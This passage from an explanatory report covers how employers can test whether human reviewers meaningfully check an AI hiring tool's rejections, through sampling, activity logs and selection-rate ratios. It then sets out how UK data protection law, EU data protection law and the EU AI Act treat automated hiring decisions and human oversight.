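The formula assumes a very large pool. With 800 rejections, of which 24 are wrong, checking about 93 would be enough. But the formula also assumes that the second reader recognises every error. A reader who recognises only half would need to check 199 applications for the same chance of finding an error.

Finding one error shows that wrong rejections happen but gives only a rough idea of how often. If the reader finds three errors in 99 rejections, the true rate could be from under 1% to almost 9%.

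The second reader also makes mistakes, and the false errors they flag can outnumber the real ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rejections are wrong and the reader recognises half of them, but also disagrees with 5% of the 970 correct rejections. The reader would flag 15 real errors and about 49 false ones, so the employer would think that 6.4% of rejections were wrong when the true figure is 3%. A third person therefore needs to settle each disagreement, ideally by pointing to something specific in the CV. Using two second readers also shows how often careful people disagree. If they disagree with each other on 15% of applications, a first reviewer who differs from them at the same rate isn't necessarily doing badly.

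Sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, and the EDPS warns that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. To catch more errors before they take effect, an employer can hold rejection emails until the second review is finished. It can also check all the remaining rejections for any fault found in the sample.

The EDPS also recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The employer then has to weight the results. If badly parsed CVs have a one in two chance of being sampled and other CVs have a one in ten chance, each error found in the first group counts as two and each error found in the second counts as ten.

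The ICO expects organisations to document the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable margin of error. These are best set before the test, since Langer and colleagues point out that organisations can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight.

An employer that can run only one of the four tests should probably choose this one. It uses real applications, it can find unexpected errors, and some of the people it finds may still get an interview.

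### Time and pages opened

Activity records are stronger evidence that review did not happen than that it did. If nobody opened an application, no reviewer could have found a qualification in it that the software missed.

The employer should calculate the share of applications opened and the median reading time separately for each score band. An overall average of one minute could hide that reviewers spend three minutes on high scorers and two seconds on everyone else. Reviewers who leave an application open over lunch also inflate the average.

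A long reading time doesn't prove careful judgement. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people who received a warning opened nearly twice as many detail pages for the first job, but their choices weren't significantly better. An experienced recruiter may need only ten seconds to spot a missing licence. And if managers turn reading time into a target, reviewers can meet it by leaving pages open.

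### Selection rates before and after review

To measure how review changes group differences, the employer calculates the ratio of the groups' selection rates for the people the tool would have chosen, then for the people the reviewer chose. The two lists must be the same length, because comparing the tool's top 200 with the reviewer's final 20 would mix the effect of the reviewer with the effect of a shorter list. New York City's bias audits use similar ratios, but for the tool.

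In the earlier example, the tool advanced 80 of 500 women and 120 of 500 men, a ratio of 0.67. If the reviewer replaces ten of the men with ten women, the ratio rises to 0.82. The reviewer may have chosen ten women whose CVs the software misread, or picked ten at random. The ratio is the same in both cases, so this test works best alongside a blind second review.

The ratio is unstable when shortlists are small. If 8 women and 12 men are invited to interview, the ratio is again 0.67, and replacing one man with a woman raises it to 0.82. Combining many vacancies gives a steadier figure but can hide opposite patterns in different occupations, as the Danish recruitment data showed.

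The employer also needs to know applicants' demographic groups. Most of the tools in ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* had an optional question about this at the end of the process, and employers used the answers to monitor bias rather than to make decisions. People who skip the question may differ from those who answer, which could distort the ratio in either direction.

### What the log has to hold

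ICO expects employers to log when reviewers override AI decisions, and why. A log of overrides alone would contain 50 entries for reviewer A and 50 for reviewer B, with no way to calculate either person's detection rate. To run all the tests, an employer needs considerably more, whatever the law requires it to keep:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Every application, including unopened ones | Provides the total for each rate |
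| Tool version, criteria, weights and cut-off at the time | Separates changes in the tool from changes in reviewers |
| Score, rank and explanation as the reviewer saw them | Preserves the original advice if the software later rescores applicants |
| Original CV and parsed version | Lets a second reader find what the software missed |
| First judgement, and when the score appeared | Allows the two reliance measures |
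| Pages opened, and for how long | Shows which applications people could have checked |
| Final decision, who made it and whether it was part of a bulk action | Separates individual decisions from single clicks |
| Reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding | Avoids making agreement the easier choice |
| Planted cases, sampling chances and second readers' verdicts | Allows the employer to calculate error rates |
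| Demographic data, stored separately | Allows selection-rate ratios without showing reviewers the data |

Reviewers shouldn't be able to see which cases are planted or selected for a second review. They should know that the employer runs such tests, though knowing this may change how they work. Freelancers in Almog's study relied less on AI, and became less accurate, when an evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

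### The applicants nobody sees at work

Most of these tests compare decisions with the employer's own criteria. A reviewer could pass all of them while enforcing a degree requirement that has nothing to do with the job. To find out that the requirement is irrelevant, the employer would need to know how rejected applicants would have performed.

The missing information also distorts comparisons between reviewers. An employer that judges reviewers by the people they hire will find some of the mistakes made by reviewers who advance applicants the tool would have rejected, but it won't find any of the good applicants whom other reviewers rejected.

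Researchers have found partial substitutes for performance data on rejected applicants, such as records of passed-over applicants who later got a job at the same firm, or career histories on LinkedIn. An employer could also interview a random sample of the people it would otherwise reject, without telling the interviewers who they are. If 3% of those people could do the job, the employer would need to interview 99 of them for a 95% chance of meeting at least one who could, and few employers would pay for that.

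Interviewing people just below the cut-off costs less. In the earlier example, 8 of the 40 applicants in that group were suitable, and at that rate 14 interviews would be enough. The employer would learn nothing about people with very low scores, including those whose CVs the software misread. Interviewers can also be wrong, so the employer would have to hire some of these applicants to learn how they perform.

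### What employers and auditors have published

As of December 2026, no employer or auditor appears to have published either a detection rate for the people who review a hiring tool's output or the results of a blind second review. The audit of VioGén, a policing tool, measured agreement rather than detection. Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment tested professionals, but on an artificial task.

The UK regulator's findings come closest to describing what employers check, though they are based on voluntary engagement rather than an audit. Only a few employers regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. Some had dashboards or monthly bias reviews, which can show gaps between groups but not whether reviewers catch individual errors.

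In one ICO case study, an employer used a chat-based assessment that marked applicants green, amber or red. The ICO found no evidence that the employer periodically checked the tool's decisions for accuracy or bias, or tracked how often applicants marked red received job offers. The employer could easily count those offers. If hundreds of applicants were marked red and none received an offer, the employer would have good reason to suspect that the rating was determining the outcome. A few offers would show that reviewers sometimes overrule the tool, but the employer would still need the other tests to find out whether they do so in the right cases.

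## When human review counts as meaningful under UK and EU data protection law

Human review counts as meaningful under UK and EU data protection law when a person has real influence over the decision about each applicant. The law sets no minimum detection rate for reviewers. If nobody has real influence, the decision is solely automated. The applicant then has extra rights in the UK, and in the EU the employer may be prohibited from making the decision that way.

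### Article 22 and its replacement in the UK

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

There are three exceptions. An employer may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 reads like a right that applicants have to claim, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, according to the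 law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

Neither consent nor contract fits hiring well. An applicant who fears being rejected for refusing can hardly consent freely. On contracts, the EU's data protection authorities accepted in guidelines adopted in 2018 that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. An employer with 1,000 applications would find it harder to argue that it needs the software.

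The UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes scoring a person's skills or personality.

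| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Automatic rejection by score | Only under an exception | Allowed on almost any legal basis for using personal data |
| Sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin | Tighter limits | Banned unless an extra condition is met |
| After the decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |
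| Who can adjust the test | EU legislators | Ministers, by regulations that Parliament must approve |

The UK's rule on sensitive data covers decisions based even "partly" on such data, which includes trade union membership and health information. A CV may mention a union post or a period of illness, and a language model that scores the whole text may use that detail. The employer could then fall under the rule without realising it. The Act does not specify how to treat such a passing mention, so an employer that wants to automate rejections would be safer removing these details before scoring.

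### What a rejected applicant can ask for

If a UK employer makes a solely automated decision about an applicant, Article 22C requires the employer to tell the applicant about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a chapter of the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), explains what the UK regulator expects in practice.

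The information has to be about the applicant's own case, so a privacy notice that describes the software in general terms is not enough. If the tool rejected a nurse because it found no professional registration, the employer should give her that reason, not just a rejection, so that she can send her registration number.

According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the draft guidance also requires employers to give applicants information about automated decisions when first collecting their data, and again if applicants ask for their data. Applicants should therefore know about the tool before it rejects them.

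The ICO distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens before the decision takes effect and can stop it from being solely automated. Intervention happens afterwards, when the applicant asks for it. The person who handles the request needs access to all the data the tool used and the authority to change the result, and must also consider any new information the applicant provides.

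An employer has one month to act on a request, or up to three if it is complex or the person has made several. Many employers would have filled the job by then. The ICO also recommends tracking how often these reviews change the decision, since frequent changes may mean something is wrong with the tool. Infrequent changes are less informative, for the same reason that a low override rate is.

### What the regulator found

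The ICO published its findings on recruitment on 31 March 2026, the same day as the draft guidance. It had held 16 video meetings with employers and corresponded with 21 others. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO often disagreed. Employers argued that a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected people for the next stage. The ICO found this argument least convincing for rejected candidates.

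The employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. Because they wrongly thought they were not making automated decisions, they had not put the required safeguards in place. However, ICO staff found that many employers had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision that they could build on.

The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

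The ICO did not fine anyone. It says all 16 employers it judged likely to be making automated decisions agreed to act on its recommendations. The findings are the ICO's opinion of what employers told and showed it, and no court has tested them.

### Red, amber and green

The ICO's case study of a tool that marks applicants red, amber or green shows which human review it counts as meaningful. The hiring manager can see each applicant's colour and their answers to the tool's questions, and is trained to review all the scores. But the manager starts with the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The manager may review some of the ambers.

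The ICO concludes that the manager "rubber-stamped" the red ratings, so those rejections were solely automated. The manager had access to the answers, had been taught to review every score and personally rejected the applicants. None of this made the review meaningful, because the manager did not consider whether the red rating was right.

The case study does not classify amber applicants. By the same reasoning, an amber applicant has had a human decision if the manager read their answers, but not if nobody opened them. Two applicants with the same colour and rejection email could therefore have different legal rights, and neither could tell which they had.

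In a contrasting example, the tool ranks applicants by their answers to interview questions. A recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can also look at other material such as CVs, and then decides whether to advance or reject each applicant. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement.

| | Red, amber and green | Ranking with full review |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a proper review | Mostly the greens | Everyone |
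| What the reviewer uses | For the reds, little more than the colour | Scores, profiles, answers and other material |
| Low-scoring applicants | Rejected after a glance | Rejected or advanced after the recruiter weighs the tool's advice |
| Solely automated? | Yes, for the reds | No |

Neither example specifies how long a review should take, and reading time alone is a poor guide to careful judgement. But an employer whose records show nine seconds of review per low-scoring application would struggle to persuade the ICO that a reviewer had read long written answers.

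### Every applicant, at every stage

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another chapter of the draft guidance, sets expectations for reviewers. They should assess the decision early enough to affect it, be able to influence the outcome, and have the authority to change it. They should also consider the relevant data and be trained to understand the system's logic and limits. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, along with a record of the reviewer's involvement.

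As Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the regulator uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice. The draft says that human involvement "must" be active and "must" come before the employer applies the decision, but it uses the weaker "should" for the list of what a reviewer needs.

Checking a sample is not enough, because the applicants outside the sample get no review. An employer can learn a lot about its tool from a blind second review of 99 rejections, but that doesn't make the other rejections human decisions.

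The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives several recruitment scenarios that can be applied to the vacancy with 1,000 applicants. Suppose the tool emails a rejection to everyone below the cut-off, leaving 200. The reviewer then reads the top 60, fills the 20 interview places and rejects the 140 unread applications in bulk.

| Applicants | What happened | Probable status in the ICO's view |
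|---|---|---|
| 150 | Gave the wrong answer to a knock-out question | Not a decision by the tool |
| 650 | Scored below the cut-off and got an automatic email | Solely automated |
| 140 | Scored above the cut-off, but nobody read their applications | Solely automated |
| 40 | Rejected after the reviewer read their applications | Human decision, if the reviewer weighed more than the score |
| 20 | Interviewed face to face, then hired or rejected | Human decision |

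The employer would owe safeguards to 790 people. It could easily overlook 140 of them, because they passed the tool's threshold and a person clicked "reject".

The treatment of knock-out questions is the weakest part of this scheme. The ICO exempts them because a person set the rule, but a person also set the cut-off for scores. The difference is that the tool must evaluate an application to score it, whereas the applicant answers a knock-out question directly. If a language model reads the CV to work out whether someone has a required qualification, it is evaluating the application, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply even though the result is still yes or no.

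The exemption also excludes some of the people human review would help most. An applicant who accidentally clicked "no" when asked about their right to work could correct the mistake in one email, but on the ICO's reading, Article 22C doesn't entitle them to a review. Articles 22A to 22D do not define "decision", so a court could disagree.

### Why designing the tool does not count

Recruiters and psychologists often help to choose a tool's criteria and weights, and an employer might argue that human judgement enters the process at this stage. These choices may affect more applicants than later review does, since changing one weight can reorder the whole list.

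The ICO does not count designing the model as meaningful human involvement, because design happens long before the model assesses any particular applicant and so cannot change an individual outcome. A panel could choose sensible weights for a nursing job and still have no way of knowing that the software would miss one applicant's registration. Entering the data for the system to process doesn't count either.

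The ICO's test, however, covers the reviewer's authority, training and attention, and does not require the reviewer to be good at finding errors. Reviewer B in the earlier example, whose overrides were no better than random, could pass by reading every application and considering the score. Applying the test can therefore reveal which employers treat review as a formality, but not which have reviewers who try hard and still miss most of the tool's mistakes.

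It is unclear whether review counts as meaningful when a reviewer reads everything but nearly always agrees with the tool. The ICO says reviewers shouldn't give the tool's recommendations disproportionate weight, but it sets no maximum rate of agreement. If reviewers record their own judgements before seeing the tool's score, an employer with a high agreement rate could use those records as evidence that the reviewers didn't simply defer to the score.

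### Whether the guidance is final

As of early December 2026, the ICO does not appear to have published its final guidance on automated decisions. The consultation closed on 29 May. In August, Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) said the final version was still expected that summer, but the ICO's own list of planned guidance, *Technology*, gives "Winter 2026". On 13 November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still referred to the guidance as forthcoming.

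Articles 22A to 22D already apply, but the delay means employers are working from a draft whose details could change. The ICO's basic position is unlikely to change, because it has said for years that human involvement must be more than a token gesture.

A statutory code of practice will follow, though Arnold & Porter do not expect it to take effect before 2027. It will carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account. Breaking the rules on automated decisions can already lead to a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers can also make regulations specifying which kinds of review do or do not count as meaningful, which could override the ICO's interpretation.

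### When the score is itself the decision

EU law has developed mainly through cases about credit. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms and said that lenders made the actual decisions.

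Suppliers of hiring tools often say that their product only produces a score and that the employer makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected a similar argument about credit scores in SCHUFA (C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person.

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a significant effect. The doubtful point was whether a score could be a decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court relied on the German court's statement that a poor score led lenders to refuse credit in almost all cases. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, it was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender were treated as making a decision, the agency that produced the score would not have to explain it, and the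 lender usually couldn't.

The reasoning fits some hiring tools closely. Suppose a testing company scores applicants by its own method and employers reject nearly everyone who scores below 50. The score then largely determines the outcome, as SCHUFA's did, and the testing company might be making the decision under Article 22, even if someone at the employer clicks "reject" afterwards.

SCHUFA chose its own method and sold scores to many lenders, but a recruitment software supplier often follows one employer's instructions and criteria when it processes applications. In that case, the employer would probably be responsible for the score as well as the rejection. Ranks are harder to classify than scores. An applicant ranked 201st may miss out only because the reviewer stopped at 200, and could have got an interview if fewer people had applied.

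It is also unclear how much reliance counts as "strongly". In the experiments described earlier, severely biased advice changed most of the decisions it could have changed, while the Italian and German professionals barely followed their tool. An employer could gauge its own reviewers' reliance by counting how many low-scoring applicants reach an interview. If almost none do, its position looks like that of the lenders. The employer could reply that the low scorers were unsuitable, but the Court did not ask whether SCHUFA's scores were accurate.

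As of December 2026, the Court does not appear to have ruled on a score for job applicants. Its SCHUFA judgment came after the UK left the EU, so it does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account. The UK's requirement to consider profiling could lead them to a similar result.

### What an explanation has to contain

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which then failed to explain the result adequately.

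According to the CJEU's press release, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm, and a complicated formula would not be a sufficient explanation. It may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

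In the weighted score example from the beginning of this subject, skills have a weight of 0.3, experience 0.5 and written answers 0.2, so an applicant with marks of 80, 60 and 90 scores 72 and misses the cut-off of 74. The employer could explain that experience counted for half of the score and that an experience mark of 64 would have been enough. An applicant whose CV lists a job that the software missed would then know what to challenge.

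Language models make it harder to explain a score, because the reasons they generate may not be the real ones, and the Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". An employer could disclose its instructions and criteria, then change one detail of the CV and rerun the model to see whether the score changes. If the score also changes when the model is rerun with the same inputs, the employer would have difficulty giving any honest explanation.

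A company that objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains. An employer therefore can't refuse to explain a decision simply because its supplier calls the scoring method confidential.

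### How a court tested a claim of human review

The best-known case about whether human review was real concerns drivers rather than job applicants. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It argued that humans made these decisions, because specialist staff in Kraków investigated and two of them had to agree before closing an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

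The appeal court disagreed. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and the drivers had no opportunity to give their side beforehand. The court concluded that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic.

Uber's procedure sounds stricter than most hiring processes, which rarely need two people to agree on a rejection. It failed because the company could not prove that the people involved had exercised judgement. An employer that says "two recruiters approve every rejection" could face the same questions about what those recruiters knew and looked at. Its own activity records might show this, which could help or hurt its case.

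Hearing from the people affected mattered more in the Uber case than it would before an ordinary rejection, because Uber was accusing them of fraud and taking away work they already had. For a job application, a court might accept a careful reading of the CV as meaningful review, even without a conversation.

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the court in the Ola case ordered the company to explain automated systems that affected drivers' work and pay, including a score for the probability of fraud. Both courts were willing to consider what a score led to in practice, whatever the company called it.

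### If full review costs too much

Employers can object that they buy ranking tools to avoid reading every application, so a rule that someone must properly consider each one removes much of the benefit. The ICO accepts that these tools exist to reduce human labour, and it saw the conflict between speed and review among the employers it spoke to.

It concludes that UK employers don't have to review every application. They can either ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about each applicant, or automate decisions openly and provide the safeguards. They can't automate most rejections and omit the safeguards by calling the process decision support.

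An employer that openly automates these decisions could save a lot of time. Reading the 650 applications below the cut-off at three minutes each would take 32.5 hours. If each review on request takes 30 minutes, the employer would save time as long as fewer than 65 of those applicants (10%) ask for one. The employer would also have to explain each decision, but software could produce much of the information needed if its records are good enough.

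The saving depends on most rejected applicants not asking, and some of those who don't ask may be suitable. Clear explanations would help applicants decide whether to ask, but would probably also increase the number of requests. An employer that wants few requests therefore has some reason to keep its explanations vague, although the draft guidance does not allow vague explanations.

This choice is much narrower in the EU, where an employer must first qualify for one of the exceptions to Article 22. The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties for hiring tools, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

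In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The proposed text would list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and state that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. That would help an employer with 1,000 applicants justify solely automated decisions even if its staff could read every application. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change, and the existing article applies until they do.

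## What the EU AI Act requires of hiring tools and employers

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by their purpose, so a tool that ranks applicants falls under its stricter rules even if a person reads every application. The Act divides the duties between the provider (the company that develops the tool) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it, usually the employer). Most of the duties that matter for hiring start on 2 December 2027.

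### Which hiring tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job adverts, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. A high-risk tool is legal, but its provider and the employers that use it must meet extra requirements.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III of the AI Act. Under data protection law, by contrast, a proper human review can take a decision out of the rules on automated decisions. *Employment*, the Commission's page of worked examples, classifies a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even though recruiters are free to override it, because its scores are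 a primary input into the decision. Many employers told the UK regulator that their tools only supported decisions, but that argument would not help them under the AI Act.

The Act covers only software that infers how to produce its output. A knock-out question applies a fixed rule, so it is probably outside the Act. A weighted score may also be outside it if people set the weights and enter the marks themselves. If a model produces the marks from the CV, the Act applies.

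General chatbots are harder to classify because their risk category depends on the use the provider intends, judged from its instructions, contracts and marketing. The European Commission would treat a chatbot as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude hiring. If the provider does exclude hiring but a recruiter still uses the chatbot to rank CVs, the employer may itself become the provider under Article 25. It would then have duties it could hardly fulfil, such as documenting how the system works. Most of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT for something, so some employers could end up in this position without knowing it.

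### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III tools that do not materially influence decisions. The tool must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- prepare for an assessment that comes later

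The exception never applies to a tool that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate them. Scoring applicants is profiling, so a ranking tool cannot qualify, however carefully people review its output.

The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

| What the tool does | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants or labels them "high fit" and "low fit" | High-risk |
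| Checks a professional accreditation against an official register | Exempt |
| Organises CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Writes a job description from requirements a recruiter has set | Exempt |
| Works out the required qualifications itself | High-risk |
| Looks for bias in anonymised past hiring decisions | Exempt |
| Looks for inconsistent decisions by evaluating individual recruiters | High-risk |

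A CV parser may lose its exemption when it feeds a ranking tool. The European Commission treats connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. This is sensible, because a parser that misses a nurse's registration can do as much damage as a badly chosen weight in the ranking tool.

The last row of the table affects employers that want to test their reviewers. An employer can calculate override rates from a log without using AI. But if it bought an AI system to identify which recruiters make poor decisions when they overrule the ranking tool, that system could be high-risk too.

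Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies. They must document their reasoning and register the tool in an EU database before selling it. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a tool to avoid the rules.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. None appears to have come out by early December. The Act itself bars exemptions for tools that profile people, so the final guidelines cannot remove that rule.

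### What a reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. It lists five things the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The list covers every kind of high-risk system, including those used by the police and border guards, so applying it to hiring takes some interpretation:

| Article 14(4) | What the reviewer must be able to do | What a hiring tool would have to show or allow |
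|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Known weak spots, such as foreign qualifications, and current faults, such as CVs that failed to parse |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training or reminders that the scores can be wrong and that people tend to follow them |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | What the score measures, how the list is sorted, and whether a blank means a low score or none |
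| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Access to every application, and a way to advance anyone or undo a rejection |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop control that also holds messages waiting to go out |

Under point (a), someone needs to see the scores as a whole as well as check individual applications. If the median score falls from 68 to 51 the day after a software update, the tool has probably changed, not the applicants. A reviewer who opens one file at a time would not see that drop.

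Point (b) is a weak requirement, because a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still be influenced by it. The warning in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment did not significantly improve people's choices, so an on-screen notice might satisfy point (b) while changing few decisions.

A provider could also formally comply with point (c) but leave reviewers more confused, as HR managers were when Kalff and Simbeck showed them a model's general ranking criteria. The provider could check for this by asking a few recruiters what a given score means and counting the correct answers.

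Some hiring systems remove low scorers before the reviewer sees the list. This may conflict with Article 14(4)(d), because reviewers cannot disregard the score of an applicant they do not know about. An archive of removed applicants that the reviewer can open would probably meet the requirement, even if few reviewers open it. Point (d) also allows for reversing an output, which suggests that a tool may reject someone first and a person may correct it later. Article 14 does not require anyone to consider each applicant before a rejection. That protection comes from the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions.

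Under point (e), the system must be able to halt "in a safe state". In hiring, this presumably means that no more rejections go out and every applicant stays in the process. The person overseeing the system also needs permission to stop it. Some Workable users cannot stop the agent, so an employer would have to give them more permissions or assign oversight to a colleague who can.

### What the provider does and what the employer does

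| Duty | Provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Write them, covering accuracy, known risks and oversight measures (Article 13) | Follow them (Article 26) |
| Human oversight | Build measures into the tool, or specify measures for the employer (Article 14) | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support (Article 26) |
| Logs | Make the tool record events automatically (Article 12) and keep the logs it controls (Article 19) | Keep the logs it controls (Article 26) |
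| Notice | None to applicants | Tell applicants, workers and workers' representatives (Article 26) |
| Individual explanations | None to applicants | Explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) |

A provider could use its instructions to shift most of the work to employers. It might advertise the time a tool saves while its instructions require a trained recruiter to read every application the tool would reject. In the example vacancy, that would take a full working week. An employer that skipped the reading would break Article 26, so employers need to see the instructions before they buy.

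The instructions must state how accurate the tool is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. An employer could use those figures to decide where reviewers should check most carefully. Article 13 does not require the provider to report how often reviewers catch the tool's errors.

Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. The Act does not define support, but it obviously includes time. Even a skilled recruiter can make little use of the authority to override with nine seconds per application. An employer would also struggle to show that its reviewers have authority if managers treat every override as a sign of resistance to AI.

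The Act requires providers and employers to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 12 sets out the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system runs, but does not list what a hiring tool must record. It does list what must be recorded for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, including the identity of the people who verified the results. A hiring log could therefore comply without showing who reviewed an applicant or whether anyone opened the application. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the employer may not control the logs and would need a contract that gives it access.

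If a high-risk system makes decisions about applicants or helps people make them, employers must tell the applicants that it is being used. This duty is broader than the UK's safeguards, which apply only to solely automated decisions. But employers need not disclose the score or the cut-off, or say whether a person read the application. Before using a high-risk tool in the workplace, employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives, which would cover staff who apply for an internal post.

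The maximum fine for breaching the provider's main duties or Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. National authorities will supervise most hiring tools, but the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider when the AI is built into a very large online platform such as LinkedIn.

### The right to an explanation

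Article 86 lets people ask an employer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of a decision. The employer must have based the decision on a high-risk tool's output, and the decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination would have a good case for meeting this test.

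Careful human review does not remove this right. In the example vacancy, the reviewer read and rejected 40 applications. Those applicants would probably have no claim under the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, but they could ask for an explanation under Article 86 if the ranking contributed to the result. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

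If an applicant scored 72 and the reviewer read only applications that scored 74 or more, the employer would have to admit that the score determined whether anyone read the application. But Article 86 gives the applicant no right to a new review and sets no deadline for the employer's reply.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The separate proposal to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR has not yet become law.

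| Date | What it means for hiring |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty and the first bans began to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules began to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III tools, including Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 |
| 2 August 2030 | Older tools intended for public authorities must comply |

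The amendment did not change the wording of those five articles, Article 86 or Annex III's entry on hiring. It also kept the rule that tools profiling people are always high-risk. The Act still bans using biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety purposes.

Article 111(2) is less noticeable than the delay but could matter more to applicants. The Act will cover a high-risk tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private employer could therefore keep using an old tool without taking on the new duties. Suppliers update their software often, and replacing the language model that scores CVs looks like a significant change, while changing the dashboard's colours does not. Many updates will fall somewhere in between, and some suppliers may have a reason to delay improvements.

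An applicant who relied on Article 86 now would probably fail. On a literal reading, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, because it belongs to a chapter that the amendment did not postpone. But the right applies only to high-risk tools, and the article that classifies tools as high-risk does not apply yet. Any tool in use today was also on the market before the cut-off date in Article 111(2).

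Two other changes already affect employers. They used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who use AI had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. The amendment also lets employers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data would work. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. This permission removes one obstacle to comparing selection rates before and after human review, though employers have no duty to make the comparison.

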